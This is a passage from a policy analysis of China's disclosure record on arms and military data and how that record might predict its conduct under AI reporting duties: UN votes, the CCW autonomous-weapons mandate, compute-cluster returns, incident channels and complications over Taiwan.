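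- **Military AI in general.** The Assembly approved the exchanges by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against. China is not among the opponents or the abstainers, so it almost certainly voted in favour.
- **AI in nuclear command systems.** By 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of these systems. The other four members of the P5 all voted against. China did not, though it may have abstained.
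- **Autonomous weapons.** The text passed by 164 votes to 6. The United States and Russia again opposed it, and China was one of seven states that abstained.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar general resolution in 2024. Within a year, it was objecting that the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States also said it was pleased to join the consensus on a resolution about cyber security, so it was not rejecting every UN process on new technology.

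The informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen told the meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend. In another statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs spoke of "huge risks" and called on countries to exercise restraint in developing military AI.

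The two statements are compatible, but neighbours cannot learn from either what the PLA is building. They follow the approach of China's white papers, in which China explains its intentions and says little about its capabilities. Supporting the exchanges also required little of China, because the Assembly asked governments for their views, not for a list of the AI systems their armed forces use. China's vote therefore doesn't show whether it wanted real progress or wanted to look cooperative while disclosing nothing.

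China made its clearest commitment on military AI outside the UN. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was significant, but it doesn't require either country to share information with the other, including how its command system works.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision

China has been more cautious about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's intervention. It abstained in 2023, when a UN committee first voted on a resolution about them. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The United States voted for that resolution but against one in 2025, when China abstained again. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names 21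 sponsors at its head, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council.

In October 2026 the same committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an "instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. So China either supported the call or abstained.

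The decision lay with the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose meeting in Geneva ran from 16 to 20 November and into the following morning. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Seven states had proposed finishing a draft treaty within a year. The committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed two years, with fifteen days of negotiation in each.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night of talks. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied binding rules, and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and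 restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

They are supposed to do so by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the result a "significant achievement" and campaigners calling it "watered-down". Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, notes that the eventual text may carry no legal obligations. Nobody has settled whether it would require states to report anything.

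As a party to the convention, China joined the consensus. Løvold and the Associated Press blame Russia and the United States for weakening the text and do not mention China as an obstacle. This is some evidence that China was less opposed to negotiating than the other two, but not strong evidence, because the key sessions were closed and a government that shared Russia's doubts could have let Russia do the objecting.

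China's definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more than its vote. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning such weapons as "unacceptable" and regulating the rest.

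If a future agreement used that definition and asked each state to declare its autonomous weapons, a drone that found and attacked tanks by itself but had an abort switch would not count. China, or any other state, could deploy thousands of them and truthfully submit a nil return, which is why supporters of a treaty want a wider definition. China defends its definition by arguing that governments cannot regulate something until they agree what it is, and that a vague rule could cover ordinary weapons with some automatic functions. The first argument is reasonable, but states could easily accept both a ban and a declaration requirement if few real weapons met the definition.

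One CCW protocol already requires the yearly report on mines and booby-traps that China submitted during its boycott of the Register. If the parties agree on a new protocol, they will have a precedent for including a similar reporting duty, and China will have already complied with one.

| Text | China | United States | Duty to report facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
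| Political Declaration, 2023 | Stayed out | Led it | None, but a promise to release "appropriate information" |
| Summit document, Seoul, 2024 | Stayed out | Endorsed | None |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Almost certainly in favour | Against | None |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Not against | Against | None |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Against | None |
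| Declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | None |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Undecided |

By late 2026 the United States was opposing international rules on military AI more openly than China was. In 2023 and 2024, when the United States was more supportive, China stayed out of the two texts led by the United States and its allies. China seems to prefer UN processes to arrangements designed by a smaller group, but there is little sign in the table that it wants more disclosure in either setting.

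### Civilian AI and China's own proposals

China has been much more active on civilian AI. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one in July, and each government supported the other's. China urged rich countries to give poorer ones equal opportunities to use AI, according to Fortune (2024). Its resolution was about access to the technology and did not cover information on risks or military uses.

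In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China backed both. The panel summarises existing research, and its members serve as individuals, so a Chinese scientist on it does not report for the Chinese government. Governments do not have to give the panel data, and it does not cover military AI. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

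The agreement had broken down further by November. In a UN committee, 79 states voted for a new draft on AI governance, 57 voted against it and 47 abstained (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had introduced the draft, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The draft supports the work of the panel and the dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). The dispute was largely about the UN's role in AI, so the vote does not show which states support transparency.

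China argues that AI rules should be made through the UN because the alternatives leave most countries out. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's own advisory body that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. China made the same argument in the Xiong'an Vision of October 2026, which calls for UN-centred rules and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI. The complaint is accurate, but it is also convenient for China, which can expect more support in the General Assembly than in a meeting of rich democracies and would not be bound by the Assembly's resolutions.

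China also takes part in AI diplomacy outside the UN. In 2023, it joined the United States in signing the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. In February 2025, it signed the statement of the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both texts set out principles. At Bletchley, governments supported more transparency from the companies that develop the most advanced AI but did not commit to reporting to each other.

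In its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance, China called for a system to test and assess AI risks and for the sharing of information on threats. It also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese regulators already collect some of the information needed for an exchange on threats. But China did not specify which threats governments should report, how soon or to whom, and it did not offer to start sharing such information before others did.

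## How far the military record can forecast AI reporting

The argument for forecasting China's AI reporting from its military record is that China has answered requests for military information in much the same way for over thirty years, so it will probably answer requests for AI information the same way. But governments could ask for very different things in the name of AI reporting, and the record suggests that China would cooperate with some requests and refuse others.

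### Four kinds of AI reporting duty

Existing proposals cover computing power, incidents, safety practices and military uses.

The strictest text on computing power is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would require each state to report any training run, the process that sets a model's weights, before it begins if it would use more than 10²² operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The report would include all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. Scher and colleagues admit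 that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for monitoring large training runs instead, because people understand the dangers too poorly to write rules against dangerous AI itself.

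The European Union's AI Act already imposes a milder duty. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe have to comply, but the Chinese government does not have to report anything.

China and the United States have agreed on a first step for handling AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and both governments announced one within a week. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, quoted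 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline or obliges either government to report anything.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in November that the two governments plan to share methods of testing advanced models for safety. They could do this without sharing any test results.

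Proposals on military uses are vaguer. The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, spent 2026 studying confidence-building measures. Its interim report, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (United Nations, 2026), suggests voluntary declarations, notification of incidents, communication channels and common terms for new technologies. The board expects such measures to remain "incremental and non-binding in the near term". It has not decided whether measures for military AI should cover accidents, hostile acts or both, or which actors they should apply to. Its recommendations are due in June 2027.

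In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto suggests adapting the European system of military exchanges to AI, including for states outside the OSCE. At the A Coruña summit, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) acknowledged risks such as miscalculation and loss of control. But Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations.

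### From the record to a forecast

A forecast of Chinese conduct under any of these duties needs three premises:

1. China's past filing reveals stable preferences about disclosure.
2. Those preferences concern features of a mechanism, such as its legal force, as well as the particular weapons or budgets it covers.
3. AI reporting duties share those features.

There is good evidence that China's approach to military transparency has been stable. China held to its one condition on Taiwan until the United States met it. Its Register returns have remained sparse, and its preference for openness about intentions has changed little.

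The evidence that features matter is more mixed. China left the Register and came back as the treatment of Taiwan changed, while the basic request for data stayed much the same. But it stopped reporting civil plutonium even though the guidelines had not changed, probably because the facts had become more sensitive. A forecaster should therefore consider what a reporting duty would reveal as well as how its rules work.

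The features that AI duties share with the older mechanisms vary from one duty to the next. The table shows what China would probably do if each feature were the only one that mattered:

| Feature | Computing power | Incidents | Safety practices | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | Stay out if returns name Taiwan | Join, but suspend contact in a dispute over Taiwan | Join, unless Taiwan has its own seat | Stay out if exporters list sales to Taiwan |
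| Choice of form | Send one national total | Send short notices without causes | Describe rules, omit test results | Describe policy, name no systems |
| UN setting | Join more readily | Prefer a UN channel to a bilateral one | Join more readily | Join more readily, but give no more detail |
| Binding force | File regularly | Report whatever the text clearly covers | File regularly | File if it joins, but resist joining |
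| Verification | Declare civilian clusters more fully | Report what inspectors could discover | Give results that others can repeat | Refuse to join |
| Military sensitivity | Omit clusters that the PLA uses | Keep military accidents secret | Share methods, except on cyber and biological weapons | Omit almost everything |
| Reciprocity | Little effect | Unclear | Little effect | Little effect |

The forecast about Taiwan is the best supported, because China did what it had said it would do. China has also preferred less detailed forms in both UN mechanisms. The effects of binding force and verification cannot be separated, because China's good record on chemical declarations comes from a treaty that is both binding and verified.

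The evidence that China's reporting depends on reciprocity is weak, because its lapses in reporting military spending and plutonium did not follow lapses by other large powers. Reciprocity might matter more in an incident channel between two governments, since neither would gain much by sending alerts to a partner that sent none.

The forecast about the UN setting already looks doubtful. China stayed out of two texts on military AI led by the United States and its allies, but it took only days to accept Bessent's proposal for a bilateral channel. It may object more to rules that a small group writes for everyone than to dealing directly with Washington.

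### An alert is not a yearly return

China's yearly returns are a poor guide to how it would use an AI incident channel, because officials prepare a return over months and send an alert in the middle of a crisis. China's use of crisis contacts with the United States is a closer precedent, and it is discouraging. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

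Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the 2024 AI talks with its approach to climate talks, which China had treated partly as a way to stabilise relations. If China sees the incident channel the same way, it could suspend the channel to show displeasure over Taiwan, even if the reporting form does not mention Taiwan or require any information about it.

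China's record suggests that it would be less likely to report an AI incident if the incident were militarily sensitive. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company accidentally breaks into a foreign bank. China would probably report this, because the bank will probably notice and its government might suspect an attack, which gives China a strong reason to explain. But if a PLA drone ignored its operators in a desert exercise and nobody abroad found out, China would probably stay silent, since it would gain little by reporting the accident and would reveal a weakness. Other armed forces would probably stay silent about such an accident too.

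China could at least learn of some civilian incidents quickly, since its own rules already require companies to report them within hours.

### A yearly return on large computing clusters

Suppose the UN asked every member to report, by 30 April each year, the large AI clusters on its territory at the end of the previous year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a cluster as an interconnected collection of AI servers and support equipment. Members could give each cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the unit that Scher and colleagues use. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second.

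Their treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 units. Sixteen units cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. That threshold suits a treaty meant to stop secret training, but it would fill a yearly return with small entries. A threshold of 10,000 units would be more practical for a return.

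The definition of a cluster would still affect what a state reports. If a building held two unconnected groups of 9,000 units each, the state would report 18,000 units under Scher and colleagues' definition, which counts chips in one place as a single cluster. It would report nothing if only connected servers counted together.

Now take an invented state with five clusters. Three belong to companies and have 100,000, 40,000 and 30,000 units. The armed forces run one of 20,000 and a university runs one of 10,000. The UN could offer a choice of forms, as it does for military spending:

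| Form | What other governments learn |
|---|---|
| Full list | The size, operator and location of each cluster, including the military one |
| Summary | Companies have 170,000 units, the armed forces 20,000 and universities 10,000 |
| Single figure | 200,000 units |
| Nil | No cluster reaches the threshold, which this state could not honestly claim |

The single figure would not show how the chips were divided among clusters. A total of 200,000 units could be one large cluster or twenty of the minimum size. If the chips ran at half their theoretical speed, the large cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, while a small one would need about 234. Connecting several sites would narrow the gap, but other governments could not know whether the state had done so. They would also not learn that the armed forces had a cluster.

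China would probably choose the single figure if the UN offered it. Offering it would therefore make a Chinese return more likely but less informative. Yearly totals might still be worth having because they would show how fast China's capacity was growing. If the UN insisted on the full list, China might leave out the military cluster or stay out altogether, and the record does not show which is more likely.

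#### How Taiwan could get into the return

Taiwan could cause trouble in at least three ways:

- **Clusters on the island.** Taiwan could not report them if the UN accepted returns only from members, as it does for the Register. Beijing might include them in its own total, and other governments would object.
- **Foreign owners.** If the form also covered facilities abroad and an American company had a cluster in Taiwan, Washington would have to write "Taiwan" as the location, which would look much like its old Register footnotes.
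- **Chip suppliers.** Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. If states had to say where their chips came from, it would appear in nearly every return.

The last of these would be far harder to settle than the dispute in the Register. There, the United States was the only exporter that listed Taiwan, so it could resolve the dispute by itself. Applying the 2006 compromise to AI reporting would also lose more information, because it would leave out the origin of most AI chips. If each state reported a single figure for its own territory, no return would have to mention Taiwan, but readers would still need to know whether China's total included clusters on the island.

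Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for AI based on a different precedent, the inspection of Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. This precedent is promising because the inspections go on without treating Taiwan as a member state. But the agreement is older than Beijing's membership of the IAEA, so Beijing never had to approve its creation, and it might well refuse a new one for AI.

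#### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could compare a Chinese total with records of chip exports to China. As with weapons, the comparison would miss what China makes itself. It would also miss chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Those controls give China a reason for secrecy that has no real parallel in the Register, because a full return could show Washington how many restricted chips had reached China or how well Chinese chips had replaced them. Stanciuc reports that the United States kept export controls out of its September proposal, but a cluster return would raise the subject again.

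Technical methods could verify some of what China declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check how the clusters had been used. The method does not address undeclared clusters. To find those, governments would need intelligence, power records, whistleblowers or inspections of suspicious sites, all of which are in the plan by Scher and colleagues.

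### Reasons to doubt the comparison

China's record covers only about eight mechanisms, while the seven features in the table can combine in 128 ways if each is either present or absent. A forecaster can always find a combination that fits every case, but that combination may still be wrong.

China's leadership has also changed. China rejoined the Register and began reporting its military spending in 2007, under Hu Jintao. The missing plutonium reports, the gaps in spending reports since 2018 and the end of the white papers all came after Xi Jinping took over in 2012. These recent cases should count for more in a forecast than the cooperative steps of 2007. But China continued to file with the Register and under the biological convention under Xi.

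China also has a stronger bargaining position on AI than it had on arms reporting. The Register operated for nine years without China, which was a minor arms exporter when it left. An AI mechanism without either China or the United States would omit one of the two leading developers. China could therefore demand more in return for joining, and other governments would find it harder to ignore its absence. Scher and colleagues reflect this in their draft by giving the two countries the only initial seats on the governing council, where each has a veto.

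Governments generally know what weapons their forces have, but companies hold much of the information about AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a more useful comparison than the Register, because under it China collects information from civilian industry and passes it to an international body. Chinese AI companies already report a good deal to regulators, though not on computing power, so the obstacle to a national report would be more political than administrative.

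However, the officials who hold the facts would have to take part. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats can negotiate a text, but they cannot report on data centres without help from the ministries and companies that run them.

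There is also no agreed unit of AI capability. The UN Register counts a battle tank only if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes, which a government can check by weighing it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first talks to seek agreement on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model. H100-equivalents measure speed but not other things that affect training, such as memory. The military record is still of some use here. China worked for years on the P5 glossary and proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, so it would probably put effort into AI definitions and favour ones that covered few of its own sensitive systems.

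AI also changes faster than most weapons. A tank reported in 1992 may still be in service, but an AI threshold can be out of date within a year or two, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change an urgent threshold for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. In the Register, a new definition requires consensus and cannot be adopted before the next expert review.

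Late filing would also do more damage in AI reporting. China's spending return for 2020 arrived over eight months after the deadline. If a country's computing power doubled every year, a cluster return that late would show only about half of the country's current capacity. A delay of even a few days could make an incident alert useless.

### Can AI borrow from arms control?

Most specialists want to borrow selectively from arms control. Romansky (2025) writes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that AI's rapid development, civilian uses and effect on strategic calculations have helped to deadlock global talks, because states think they must trade security against ethics and law. Romansky sees confidence-building measures as a way forward because they offer a wide range of tools.

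Chinese writers have also argued for limited steps. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, saw the working-level contacts agreed in September as an attempt to make relations more stable and durable. Xiao and Wang both treat communication as worthwhile in itself. American researchers make a similar case in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

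These arguments fit China's record fairly well, because China has steadily attended meetings but has been reluctant to provide figures. They offer less support for mandatory reporting, since the two sides can get used to talking without either disclosing how many chips it has.

The UN advisory board found that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, citing the fluctuating number of returns to the spending report. The Register had kept its value partly through its links with the Arms Trade Treaty. But measures attached to a treaty also weaken if the treaty collapses. An AI return would therefore probably last longer as part of a wider agreement, such as a new protocol on autonomous weapons, provided that agreement survived.

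Mely Caballero-Anthony of Singapore told the board that confidence-building measures in Asia had been mostly informal and voluntary, while European ones had relied more on treaties and verification. So China's preference for voluntary transparency may be partly a regional habit. Caballero-Anthony also pointed out that states need such measures most when trust is lowest and they are least willing to cooperate.

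Nicholas Ritchie of the University of York, a board member, went further in questioning the old model, arguing that security risks now come less from separate weapons than from complex systems that combine technology and people. If that is right, lessons from counting tanks and missiles may not carry over well to software that a company can copy or update overnight. The board also includes Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, but the United Nations report does not identify which members supported each conclusion.

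### Do other large powers report more reliably?

A more basic objection is that China's record may only show how large powers behave. The UN spending returns allow a rough test. At six dates between October 2007 and July 2025, the five P5 states had filed the current return in 15 of 30 possible cases:

| State | Had filed, out of six |
|---|---|
| France | 4 |
| United States | 4 |
| Russia | 3 |
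| China | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |

Judging by the record of the P5 as a whole, the chance of an on-time return was one in two. Judging by China's own record, it was one in three, the same as Britain's. These estimates rest on only six dates, so one more return would change the ranking, and some of China's missing returns arrived later. The record is therefore very little evidence of a problem specific to China.

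The United States has also been an unreliable partner on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The new incident channel could fail for the same reason, even if China were willing to use it.

The objection is weaker where China has behaved differently from its peers. Britain and Russia still report their civil plutonium, for example, and the other four permanent members of the Security Council have all disclosed more than China about the size of their nuclear forces. If large computing clusters come to seem as sensitive as plutonium, these cases are a better guide to China's conduct than the average for large powers. For military AI, that average may be enough to predict what China will do, because few armed forces would willingly list their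 most advanced systems. China differs most clearly from its peers over Taiwan, since no other large power has left a reporting mechanism because of how the mechanism treats the island.
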